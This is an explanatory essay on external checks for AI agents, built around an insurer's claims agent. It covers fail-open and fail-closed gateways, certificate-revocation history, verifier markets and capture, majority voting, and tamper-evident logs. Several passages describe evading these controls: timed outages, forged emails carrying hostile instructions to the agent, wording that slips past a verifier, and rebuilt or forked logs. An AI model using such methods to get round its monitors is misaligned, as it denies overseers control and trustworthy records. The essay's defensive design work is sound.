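### What each way of saving time gives up

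The simplest way to reduce the delay is to check fewer actions. If the insurer checks only the decision to pay or refuse and the transfer or refusal letter that carries it out, the checks add 0.6 seconds to a claim instead of 12. But the letter to the widow would go unchecked. Harmless-looking actions can also lead to serious ones. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an email inbox an agent reads is also a source of hostile instructions, and they treat even low-risk reading as needing authorisation. If the insurer exempts reading, its protection against the forged email depends entirely on catching the payment that follows.

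Approving a plan in advance takes one check per claim, but the verifier would have to judge the plan before the agent had read the photographs, the garage's estimate or the forged email. Surapani and colleagues argue for authorising each action instead of giving an agent broad trust at the start. A compromise is to approve a limited range of actions, such as paying this garage up to 2,000 euros by the end of the week, and let the gateway enforce the limits without consulting the verifier again. However, the gateway would then allow a payment of 1,990 euros for the 1,840-euro door.

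Running a copy of the verifier on the insurer's own computers avoids the delay of sending requests over the internet and keeps checks working when the connection fails. It also keeps the customer's file inside the company. But the verifier could no longer limit the insurer's trial requests, and the insurer might be able to alter the copy. The copy would also be slightly out of date, so it would miss newly discovered types of forgery until its next update.

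Checking afterwards adds no delay, but it can't stop a bad action. How much that matters depends on how soon the check follows and whether the operator can undo the action. The insurer's agent takes about 139 actions in two minutes, and on average 0.14 of them are bad. If the verifier reviews every action within two minutes and the bank can still recall a payment, the insurer loses little. Faster systems do more damage in the same time. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), a rule from the US stock market regulator, describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it can enter orders worth 720 million dollars.

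An insurer could also combine these approaches. Its agent could keep reading files and drafting letters while the verifier checked those steps, and wait only before sending a letter or moving money. That would remove most of the delay, but by the time the verifier finished, the agent might already have read a file it had no good reason to open.

### Failing open and failing closed

The gateway needs a time limit after which it stops waiting for a verdict. When the limit passes, it either lets the action go ahead (*fails open*) or keeps it blocked (*fails closed*). With a shorter limit, the gateway treats more slow verdicts as missing.

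Suppose the verifier answers 99.9% of requests in time. The insurer's agent takes 3 million actions a month, so about 3,000 get no answer. On average, 3 of these are bad. Failing open lets those 3 through, while failing closed holds up the 2,997 good ones. Both figures are small compared with the verifier's own errors. With a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, it would let through about 150 bad actions a month and wrongly refuse about 30,000 good ones even if it always answered. On these numbers, failing open seems sensible, because it lets through only about 2% more bad actions.

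That calculation assumes that outages happen at random, but a fraudster who can cause an outage will choose when it happens. Availability of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. If a fraudster with 50 forged payment instructions ready floods the verifier with traffic for those 43 minutes, failing open could let all 50 through, and the verifier's availability for the month would still be 99.9%.

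The insurer runs the gateway, so it could also cause an outage by scheduling maintenance for the hour when it sends its settlement letters, or by setting a time limit so short that most verdicts arrive too late. A check that failed open would then be close to voluntary. A log of unanswered requests would at least let a regulator see whether the harshest letters went out during outages.

Failing closed removes the incentive to cause an outage to avoid a check, but it gives anyone who wants to stop the insurer from paying claims a reason to attack the verifier. An outage would also stop the work of any other operators that used the same verifier. The harm would depend mainly on how long the outage lasted. If the gateway kept the waiting requests and sent them when the verifier returned, a 43-minute delay would hurt few customers, but a three-day delay could badly hurt a family that needed money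 for a hotel after a fire.

The insurer could treat actions differently, failing open for reading photographs, failing closed for payments to new bank accounts, and sending urgent payments to a claims handler. For a moving car, failing closed has no obvious meaning because no action is always safe.

### How online certificate checks failed

A website proves its identity with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. The certificate can last for more than a year, but the authority may have to revoke it sooner, for example if somebody steals the site's secret key. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority whether the certificate has been revoked while connecting to the site, and receives a signed answer.

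Browsers mostly failed open. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains why. Some queries failed for no particular reason, and hotel Wi-Fi networks often blocked them until the guest had logged in. If browsers had failed closed, taking down an authority's OCSP service would also have taken down many of the websites that relied on it, which would have made these services attractive targets.

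Failing open made the check almost useless against attackers with stolen keys, and ImperialViolet compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the website, and someone who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too.

In an alternative called stapling, the website fetched a signed answer in advance and sent it with the certificate, so the browser didn't need to contact the authority. But answers stayed valid for days, so an attacker could save one from before the revocation and keep using it, much as the insurer's agent could misuse an approval that lasted all week. Website owners could also request certificates that had to come with a stapled answer, but very few did, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, a notice from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

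OCSP also revealed people's browsing, because each query showed the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was about to visit. Most queries travelled unencrypted, as Mozilla notes, so others along the route could read them too. Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for ending its OCSP service (Aas, 2024, *Intent to End OCSP Service*). It deliberately kept no record of who visited what, but Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, warned that an authority could keep such records by accident or be legally compelled to collect them. The service handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak in early 2025, and running it took considerable resources. Let's Encrypt switched it off on 6 August 2025. Google's certificate authority had similar plans but postponed them to May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust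 Services' *October 2025* (2025).

Browsers began using local lists of revoked certificates instead. By 2014, Chrome had stopped making most online checks and received a daily list of important revocations. An attacker could still block the list, but had to keep blocking it from the moment of the revocation. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates, updates it every 12 hours and checks it on the user's device. The downloads total about 300 kilobytes a day. As the share of checks that used the list rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. A browser may now miss a revocation for some hours, but checking for revocations no longer reveals which sites the user visits.

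An ethics check could not simply copy this solution. A certificate's revocation status is a recorded fact and is the same for every browser, so it fits in a list. For the same reason, a delivery network could answer most of Let's Encrypt's queries from stored copies. At the peak, the network handled more than 140,000 queries a second, and about 15,000 reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. The letter to the widow is new, so no list can contain a verdict on it. A local list would help only with known facts, such as which bank accounts fraudsters have already used.

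The objection to failing open also depends on who wants the bad action to go ahead. ImperialViolet makes an exception for checks on programs that arrive by email. The sender of a malicious program usually can't interfere with the recipient's connection to the OCSP service, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder. A fraudster who sends the insurer a forged email is in the same position. But the insurer controls the gateway's connection, much as the web attacker controls the victim's. A check that fails open could therefore be useful against outside fraud but would do little to restrain the insurer itself. Failing closed is also more practical for an insurer than for a browser, because an insurer can pay for a reliable connection and doesn't have to work over hotel Wi-Fi.

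### Checks before every stock order

US stock trading shows that a law can require automatic checks before every action, even in a business that measures delay in microseconds. Before 2010, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The SEC cited an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. It also reported that a flood of mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by 93% in 2008.

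The SEC responded in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject certain orders before they reach it, including orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, have an implausible price or size, appear to be duplicates, or break a trading halt. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the controls must cover every order, whether it comes from a trader or a program. They must also be automatic unless people handle the order entirely by hand.

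The SEC accepted that the checks would slow orders down, raise costs and possibly reduce trading, but it judged that the protection justified these effects. It estimated that 1,375 brokers would together spend about $114 million at first and $113 million a year after that. Some commenters expected a single firm to spend more than $1 million a year. The SEC required some checks before the trade but let brokers look for fraud and market manipulation afterwards, as long as they did so in good time. The same division would suit the insurer, since lower offers to older customers show up only across many claims.

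The rule differs from an external ethics check mainly in who controls the checks. A broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks, though it may assign a few by contract to another broker that knows the customer better. It may use software from an exchange or another independent supplier, but only the broker may adjust the settings, and it remains responsible for the result. The SEC reasoned that the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order, and that a customer that controlled the checks would be policing itself. Some brokers have still relied too heavily on outsiders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that used vendors' controls without understanding them or let a trading venue set their limits.

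By the SEC's reasoning, the insurer should control the check for forged bank details, because it loses money if that check fails. Someone else should control the check on the widow's letter, because it examines the insurer's own conduct.

The trading checks are also much simpler than an ethical judgement. Most of them compare an order with a price, a limit or a list that the broker already has. Deciding whether a settlement is fair takes far more information, and a verifier could not weigh it in the microseconds available for checking a stock order.

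## One verifier or several

The market access rule leaves each stock broker in control of its own checks. An external ethics check would take that control away from the operator, so a law has to decide whether to give it to one body or several. With a single body, an outage stops every operator, and a mistake or a break-in affects all of them. Industry or government may also capture the body, and even an honest one would have great power over what AI systems may do. Adding verifiers reduces some of these dangers but can make others worse.

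### Every operator stopping at once

If 50 insurers, each the size of the one in the example, shared a verifier that was out of service for 43 minutes a month, they would all stop at the same time, though each would lose no more time than with an equally reliable verifier of its own. If their gateways failed closed, about 150,000 actions would have to wait. A verifier that could handle 20% more requests than it normally receives would need another three and a half hours to clear that backlog. Several verifiers could take over some of each other's work if their software and contracts allowed it.

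On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, yet staff had to repair many of them by hand. A remote verifier would be easier to restore, because its owner could fix it centrally. But a faulty update to the gateways, or to copies of the verifier on insurers' own computers, could do the same lasting damage as CrowdStrike's.

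Several verifiers can still fail together if they depend on the same supplier. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many otherwise unrelated apps and websites that relied on them.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has a similar concern about banks and insurers. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that financial institutions may come to rely on a small number of AI suppliers. Some of these suppliers offer both the models and the infrastructure to run them, which gives them considerable control over computing power, data storage and access to models. The FSB also notes that financial institutions apparently made only limited use of generative AI for critical work. A compulsory check could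 change that quickly, because any AI supplier the verifier relied on would become critical to every operator required to use that verifier.

Regulators may not know how many firms share a supplier. In the FSB's survey, which drew 28 responses, only a few authorities asked firms how critical their AI applications were. In a later reply to the FSB's draft guidance, AIUC, a company with its own set of controls for AI agents, proposed measuring, among other things, how many institutions use the same model, agent platform or data source, and how long it takes to detect and reverse an erroneous action. Another respondent, the Cyber Risk Institute, cautioned that good practice inside each institution may not be enough to deal with such risks. A regulator could therefore require every verifier to disclose its model and cloud supplier before granting it a licence.

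### One mistake or break-in, repeated everywhere

If the 50 insurers share one verifier, a fraudster who finds wording that gets a request past it can use the same wording against all of them. False alarms spread in the same way. If an update makes the verifier wrongly flag account numbers from one small bank, that bank's customers wait for their money whichever insurer they chose. But a single repair would also help all 50 insurers.

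*Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. It shows that the firms can make worse decisions overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgement each would otherwise rely on. When firms judge separately, one may recognise a good applicant whom another has overlooked. The result doesn't transfer directly to a verifier, because insurers don't compete over which claims to pay. But it does show why a regulator can't choose between one verifier and several by comparing their accuracy on single cases.

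The failure of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows that having many bodies can also spread damage. In 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion weeks before the public learned of it. Google wasn't a DigiNotar customer, but browsers accepted a certificate for almost any website from any authority they trusted, so a breach at one authority could endanger users of sites that had never dealt with it.

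The same weakness would arise if the insurer's gateway accepted an "allow" from any licensed verifier. A thief who broke into the least secure verifier could then approve forged payments at every insurer in the country. Each gateway should accept verdicts only from the verifiers that the regulator has assigned to it.

DigiNotar's case also shows an advantage of having alternatives. When browser makers stopped trusting the company, it went bankrupt within weeks, but its customers could buy certificates elsewhere. Even so, the Dutch government depended on DigiNotar for its own online services, and Microsoft delayed the update withdrawing its trust in the Netherlands at the government's request. If an intruder broke into the only verifier, a regulator could keep trusting it, halt every agent or let them all run unchecked.

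### Capture, and power without capture

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve an interest it should be overseeing, and recruitment is one way this can happen. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. They worry that shared social networks and similar ideas about risk weaken scrutiny. They discuss organisations that assess whole systems, but a verifier of individual actions would probably recruit many of the same people.

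Governments can capture a verifier too. A government that wanted quick flood payouts before an election could press the verifier to refuse every letter that disputed a flood claim. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts and funding restrictions. Several verifiers would be harder to pressure in secret, since more people would have to go along. Having several offers no protection if the government writes the rules that all of them must apply.

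A verifier can also have too much power even if nobody has captured it. Its staff might sincerely decide that insurers should never mention legal costs to bereaved customers. By changing the verifier's instructions once, they could impose that view on every insurer, even though no legislature had voted for it and some customers would want the information.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit such power by dividing it. Lawmakers would decide which risks require outside assessment, standards bodies would write the criteria, assessors would apply them, and other bodies would settle disputes. For an ethics check, this would mean published rules, a reason for each refusal, and a right to appeal to a body other than the verifier. An appeal would usually come too late for the letter in question, but it could correct the rule before the verifier applied it to thousands more.

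### The case for a single body

With one verifier, the same letter gets the same answer whichever insurer sends it. Responsibility is also clearer. If the verifier wrongly allows the letter to the widow, she and the regulator know whose judgement failed, although the insurer should still answer for sending it. A single verifier also sees requests from every insurer, so it can detect that 12 of them have been told to pay the same suspicious account.

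The main advantage of a single verifier is that operators can't shop around for a lenient one. Suppose one verifier misses 5% of bad actions and a rival misses 20%. If the insurer switches to the rival, 20 bad actions a day get through instead of 5. The insurer could switch without bad motives, since the lenient verifier probably refuses fewer good actions too. Stricter verifiers would then lose customers until they relaxed their own checks.

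Some of these benefits come from having a single standard, which several verifiers could apply. They would still interpret words such as "fair" differently, but a regulator could measure the differences by sending all of them the same test letters. Kalkar and colleagues recommend mixing tests into evaluators' routine work where feasible, so that evaluators can't tell which cases are tests. If the regulator sent 1,000 letters that ought to fail, a verifier with a 5% miss rate would let through about 50 and one with a 20% miss rate about 200, a difference far too large to be chance.

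Preventing operators from choosing their own verifier would also stop them from shopping around for approval. The regulator could assign one verifier to each insurer and forbid the insurer from taking a refused request to another. However, separate verifiers could not track suspicious accounts across insurers unless they shared lists of them.

### A market of licensed verifiers

The most developed proposals for a market involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that assess AI systems against set criteria. The idea draws on "regulatory markets" for AI. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, names Gillian Hadfield as a key architect of these markets in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set standards for outcomes, and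 licensed organisations would compete to verify that AI systems meet them. AI companies that opted in would gain a trusted signal and legal clarity.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and compel companies to pay for assessments without letting them choose the assessor. A public agency or a separate institution would license and supervise the assessors. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, as evidence that such a body needn't belong to the government. The licensing body must not carry out assessments itself, since it would then be supervising its own work.

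Each licence would cover a defined kind of work. An organisation licensed to assess AI tutors in classrooms, for example, would need a further licence to assess AI used in cybersecurity. Applicants would have to show technical expertise, knowledge of the field and sound quality management. Once researchers had validated methods for a type of assessment, licence holders would have to use them.

Competition alone wouldn't maintain standards, so the supervisor would inspect finished work. It would choose some cases at random, add those with the most serious consequences, and follow up credible complaints. It could accept an assessment, require specific corrections or find it materially deficient. An organisation that reached unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, an organisation would get no new assignments while its licence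 was under review.

Few of these arrangements exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators are in place. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, allows organisations to seek official IVO status but doesn't require anyone to use an IVO.

Evidence of support for IVOs is easier to find than evidence that they work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports a poll in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17% had a negative one. But Fathom was polling on its own proposal, and most respondents probably knew little about it.

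A 2026 study by Smith, McKenzie and Jones for a Virginia legislative commission surveyed opinion on where IVOs would help. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents found them useful mainly for high-risk uses, where harm is severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight falls short. Respondents rated a mix of IVOs and other safeguards at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. These are opinions about a system that hardly exists. The study also came from a research centre at Virginia State University where two of Kalkar's co-authors run a project, so the two works are not entirely independent.

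Kalkar and colleagues insist that an IVO's findings are evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who decide what to do about them. A binding ethics verdict, by contrast, takes effect before anyone else has looked at it. An IVO also has time to plan an assessment and hear the company's objections, whereas the insurer's verifier answers 100,000 requests a day. The IVO model would therefore suit testing and supervising verifiers better than it suits the verifier's own work.

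### Paying a verifier without buying its verdict

Credit rating agencies are the standard example of the danger of letting companies choose and pay their assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate the securities they sold. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, top-rated securities backed by risky mortgages lost their value.

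The way the agencies were paid was only one cause of the bad ratings. Their models also underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time, and an honest agency using the same model would have made the same error. Replacing the payment system would not have corrected it.

The worry still applies to ethics checks because the widow, like the investors, depends on a verdict that she neither pays for nor chooses. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, the insurer's contract would bring the verifier about 365,000 euros a year, enough to make a small firm reluctant to annoy the insurer. The verifier's mistakes can be caught sooner, though, because a regulator can test it with fake letters every week, whereas an inaccurate credit rating may take years to come to light.

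Leniency could also be selective. The insurer wants a strict check for forged bank details but would gladly accept a relaxed one for its own settlement offers. If 80 of its 100 bad actions a day are fraud and 20 are the insurer's own wrongs, a verifier could miss 1% of the fraud and 21% of the insurer's wrongs and still miss only 5% overall. Regulators would need to measure the two miss rates separately.

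Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to break the link between the company and its assessor. Companies would pay fees on a sliding scale, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the assessor. Assessors would apply with a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among those that met the technical and security requirements. A company could object to an assessor for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay for each agreed stage of work once it was complete, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto.

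The precedents support parts of this scheme. In the United States, public companies pay compulsory fees to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. But those companies still hire the auditors themselves, so the example supports a levy for the supervisor but is weak evidence for assigning assessors. Drug companies' fees help fund government review of their products, which is closer to a single public verifier. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match because it can appoint an independent expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

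Voluntary funding is weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust keeps board members off Meta's payroll, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to renew the funding.

Other safeguards apply to the assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. People moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to observe a waiting period. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues add that assessors shouldn't sell advice to the companies they assess. Under that rule, the insurer couldn't use a verifier that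 also offered to rewrite the insurer's letters so that they passed.

A pooled fund would still leave the industry with some influence, because companies could lobby over its budget and choice of administrator. Lobbying is slower and more visible than threatening to cancel a contract. A verifier would also need a contract lasting months or years, because the insurer has to connect its gateway to the verifier. Reassigning verifiers regularly would be practical only if they all used the same technical format for requests and verdicts.

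### Asking three verifiers and taking a majority

The law could require the insurer to consult three verifiers instead of one and follow any two that agree. The vote then goes wrong only if at least two make the same mistake. If each errs with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong vote is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. A 5% miss rate falls to about 0.7%, and a 1% false alarm rate to about 0.03%. If each verifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, at least two are unavailable only about 0.0003% of the time, or roughly eight seconds a month instead of 43 minutes.

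The improvement depends on the verifiers making errors independently. If all three use the same underlying model, they will probably misread many of the same letters. The table shows the effect on the insurer's 100,000 daily actions, assuming for simplicity that the three give the same verdict on some share of actions, as if they were one verifier, and err independently on the rest.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | Bad actions stopped | Good actions refused | Refusals that are right |
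|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 5% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.7% | 99 | 30 | 77% |
| Three, identical on half of actions | 2.9% | 97 | 514 | 16% |
| Three, identical on 80% of actions | 4.1% | 96 | 805 | 11% |

If the verifiers are independent on only half of all actions, half of the reduction in false alarms disappears, and if they are independent on a fifth, about four-fifths of it does. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The 60% figure can't be used directly in the table because it measures agreement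 among wrong answers, not how often verifiers would fail on the same letter. A regulator would have to measure that by giving all three verifiers the same test cases.

Verifiers that use different methods are more likely to make different mistakes, but they may also be unable to judge some actions. Suppose one of the three follows a rulebook with no rule about delay, so it always allows a letter that offers the full amount eight months late. The vote then blocks the letter only if the other two both refuse it. If each misses 5% of such letters independently, the vote misses almost 10%. Either of those two verifiers alone would protect the insurer's customers better against such letters.

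A majority rule reduces the risk from break-ins. If each of the three verifiers has an independent 1% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3%. Every insurer would face that risk if one false approval were enough, as it was with DigiNotar. If two verifiers must agree, the risk falls to about 0.03%. A secret arrangement between the insurer and one verifier would also fail unless another verifier made the same decision.

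Disagreement between verifiers identifies doubtful cases. The FSB's final guidance on AI, published in October 2026, advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A split vote could be one such trigger. But if the verifiers' errors were independent, the insurer would have nearly 3,000 split votes a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 31 people. Reviewing only the 80 or so on final payments and refusals would take one person.

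Consulting three verifiers doesn't have to take three times as long as consulting one, because the gateway can send the requests simultaneously. If each has an independent 5% chance of a slow reply, waiting for all three raises the chance of a delay to about 14%. If all three would give the same verdict, acting as soon as two agree reduces that chance to less than 1%. Checking still costs three times as much, and three companies instead of one receive the widow's correspondence.

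The insurer could spend less and share less data by consulting two verifiers first and using the third only when those two disagreed. The result would always match a vote of all three. The first two verifiers would still see every action, but if the verifiers' errors were independent, the third would see only about 2,000 of the 100,000. Those 2,000 would have to wait for a second round of checking.

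## How a log is made tamper-evident, and what that proves

Even if the insurer consults several verifiers, a regulator may later want to know what the insurer's agent did and how the verifiers answered. If the insurer can edit the record without trace, it can raise the figure in the recorded copy of its letter to the widow before the regulator sees it. In the 1990s, cryptographers developed ways to expose such edits without anyone having to judge whether the letter was fair, but someone outside the insurer must hold a small piece of evidence.

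### A chain of three entries

A hash is a fingerprint of a piece of data. It changes whenever the data does, and it has the same length for a single word as for a whole claims file. SHA-256, the hash function used in most recent designs, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The table shows three entries from the insurer's log, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

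| Entry | What the agent did | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid the garage 1,840 euros | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Offered the widow 10,000 euros | 7c1e | e05b |
| 3 | Asked a customer for photographs | e05b | 31fa |

Suppose the insurer later changes the offer in entry 2 to 20,000 euros, the full amount it owes her. Entry 2 now has a new hash, say 9d42, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, e05b. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, also leaves a mismatch.

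Each entry in a chained log is protected by the one after it, so the last entry is unprotected. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test on a log of 10,000 events, in which researchers tried edits and deletions at ten places. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those made to the final event. The 90% detection rate depends on how many places the researchers chose, since only one of the 10,000 events was unprotected.

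A more serious weakness is that the insurer controls the whole chain. After changing entry 2, it can write 9d42 into entry 3, compute a new hash for entry 3, and continue to the end of the log, leaving no mismatches. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, recording and chaining an event took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, the insurer could rebuild a day of logs in five seconds and six months of logs in 15 minutes.

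### Leaving a checkpoint with a witness

The insurer can't hide the rebuilding if someone else already has the original hash. Suppose the insurer signs the hash 31fa at 10:00 and sends it to a witness, who doesn't need to read any of the entries. That hash depends on entry 3, which contains the hash of entry 2, which contains the hash of entry 1, so it commits the insurer to all three entries. If the insurer rebuilds the chain at noon, the third entry will have a different hash from the one the witness holds.

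The idea comes from the problem of back-dated documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to stop people from back-dating a file even if the time-stamping service helped them. The company Surety has used their ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Photographs from 2018 show Haber with a copy of the *New York Times* in which he has circled Surety's current hash. To change an older document unnoticed, Surety would have to replace every surviving copy of that day's newspaper.

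A checkpoint shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but the insurer could have written it much earlier. For example, it might prepare a thousand entries recording that a claims handler had reviewed a letter, and use them as needed. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that proving a document existed before some moment requires an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe, while proving it was written after some moment requires the document to refer to something nobody could have predicted. If the verifier sent a fresh random number with each verdict and the review entry had to include it, the insurer could not prepare the entry in advance.

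The insurer can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last checkpoint. That could be 100,000 entries with one checkpoint a day, or about 700 with one every ten minutes. The 144 hashes from a day of ten-minute checkpoints take up less than five kilobytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that an operator may delay its checkpoints on purpose, so a law would need to set the interval and someone would have to notice when a checkpoint failed to arrive. An outage at the witness is less serious than one at the verifier because claims can continue, though the insurer has longer to alter recent entries.

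A dishonest insurer could also keep two logs from the start, one for the regulator and another for the widow's lawyer, which cryptographers call a fork. Each log would be consistent and could have its own signed checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested ten forks. Hash chains and more elaborate structures inside the log exposed none of them, but comparing the logs with checkpoints held elsewhere exposed all ten. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the checkpoints they receive, or that the log's keeper publish each one so that everybody sees the same value.

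Somebody also has to compare the log with the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular entry or checkpoint. Their design assumes many auditors, at least one of whom is incorruptible. A law that required the insurer to deposit checkpoints but assigned nobody to check the log against them would provide little protection.

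### Proving one entry without handing over the log

A chain is slow to check. To show that the letter to the widow is still in the log, the insurer has to supply a link for every later entry up to the checkpoint. If the letter was logged halfway through the day's entries, that means 50,000 hashes, or 1.6 megabytes, even if the chain uses only the hash of each entry and not its text. Crosby and Wallach put the figure at 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million.

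A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The online guide *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates the tree with four records. Software hashes each record, hashes the four results in two pairs, and then hashes those two results together. The last hash, at the top of the tree, becomes the checkpoint. If anyone changes a record, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it.

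To prove that entry 3 is in a log of four, the insurer supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The regulator hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, and combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2. If the final hash matches the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log when the insurer signed the checkpoint. The regulator does not see the other three entries, only two hashes computed from them.

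Each level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Seventeen levels can hold 131,072 entries, so a proof for one of the insurer's 100,000 daily entries needs 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. A proof for one entry in a six-month log of about 18 million would need only 25 hashes. Crosby and Wallach's working system produced a 3-kilobyte proof for its log of 80 million events.

A regulator also needs to know that today's log still contains everything that yesterday's did. Crosby and Wallach show how to prove this, using the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. The keeper supplies the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, the hashes of entries 3 and 4, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the hash of entry 7. The auditor can recompute the old checkpoint from the first two of these values and the new one from all five. If both results are correct, the first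 three entries are unchanged and the keeper has only added to the end. A proof of this kind takes up less than a kilobyte, even for the insurer's six months of entries.

Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the branches of the tree, which lets the keeper prove that the results of a search are complete. A regulator could ask for every settlement letter to a customer over 70 and detect whether the insurer had held one back, but only if the insurer had labelled the letters correctly. The labels also let the keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, which would help an insurer that has to keep its log for six months and doesn't want to keep it longer.

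The entries take up far more space than the proofs. If each is 2 kilobytes, the insurer's log grows by 200 megabytes a day and reaches about 37 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Ten years of entries would need about 730 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach's software handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, so it could have processed a day of the insurer's entries in under a minute.

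Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, uses these trees to keep public logs of websites' certificates. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, such as the one DigiNotar's intruder issued for Google. Other parties use the two kinds of proof to check that the logs' operators run them honestly.

An insurer can't publish its customers' claims, so its log would have far fewer readers. But Certificate Transparency works because a website's owner knows which certificates they requested, and the widow knows which letter she received. If she could demand a proof for her own entries, she could check that the letter in the log was the one she received.

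### Signatures, and keys that the recorder destroys

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature on a checkpoint, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The insurer therefore can't deny having sent a checkpoint it signed, and a witness can't invent one to incriminate the insurer. The auditor has to get the public key from a reliable source rather than accept whatever key arrives with the log, because a forger could sign a false log and enclose his own public key.

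A signature doesn't protect a log from a thief who has the secret key. Someone who breaks into the insurer's recorder at 15:00 could use the key to sign new versions of the morning's entries. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bellare and Yee, and then Schneier and Kelsey, worked on keeping earlier entries safe after such a break-in, a property Bellare and Yee called *forward integrity*.

In Schneier and Kelsey's approach, the recorder starts with a secret key, and a separate trusted computer keeps a copy. For each entry, the recorder uses its current key to compute a short authentication code, then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at 15:00 finds only the current key. He can't reverse the hash to recover the morning's keys, so if he alters a morning entry, he can't compute the right code for it. The trusted computer can derive every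 key from the first one and use them to check the codes.

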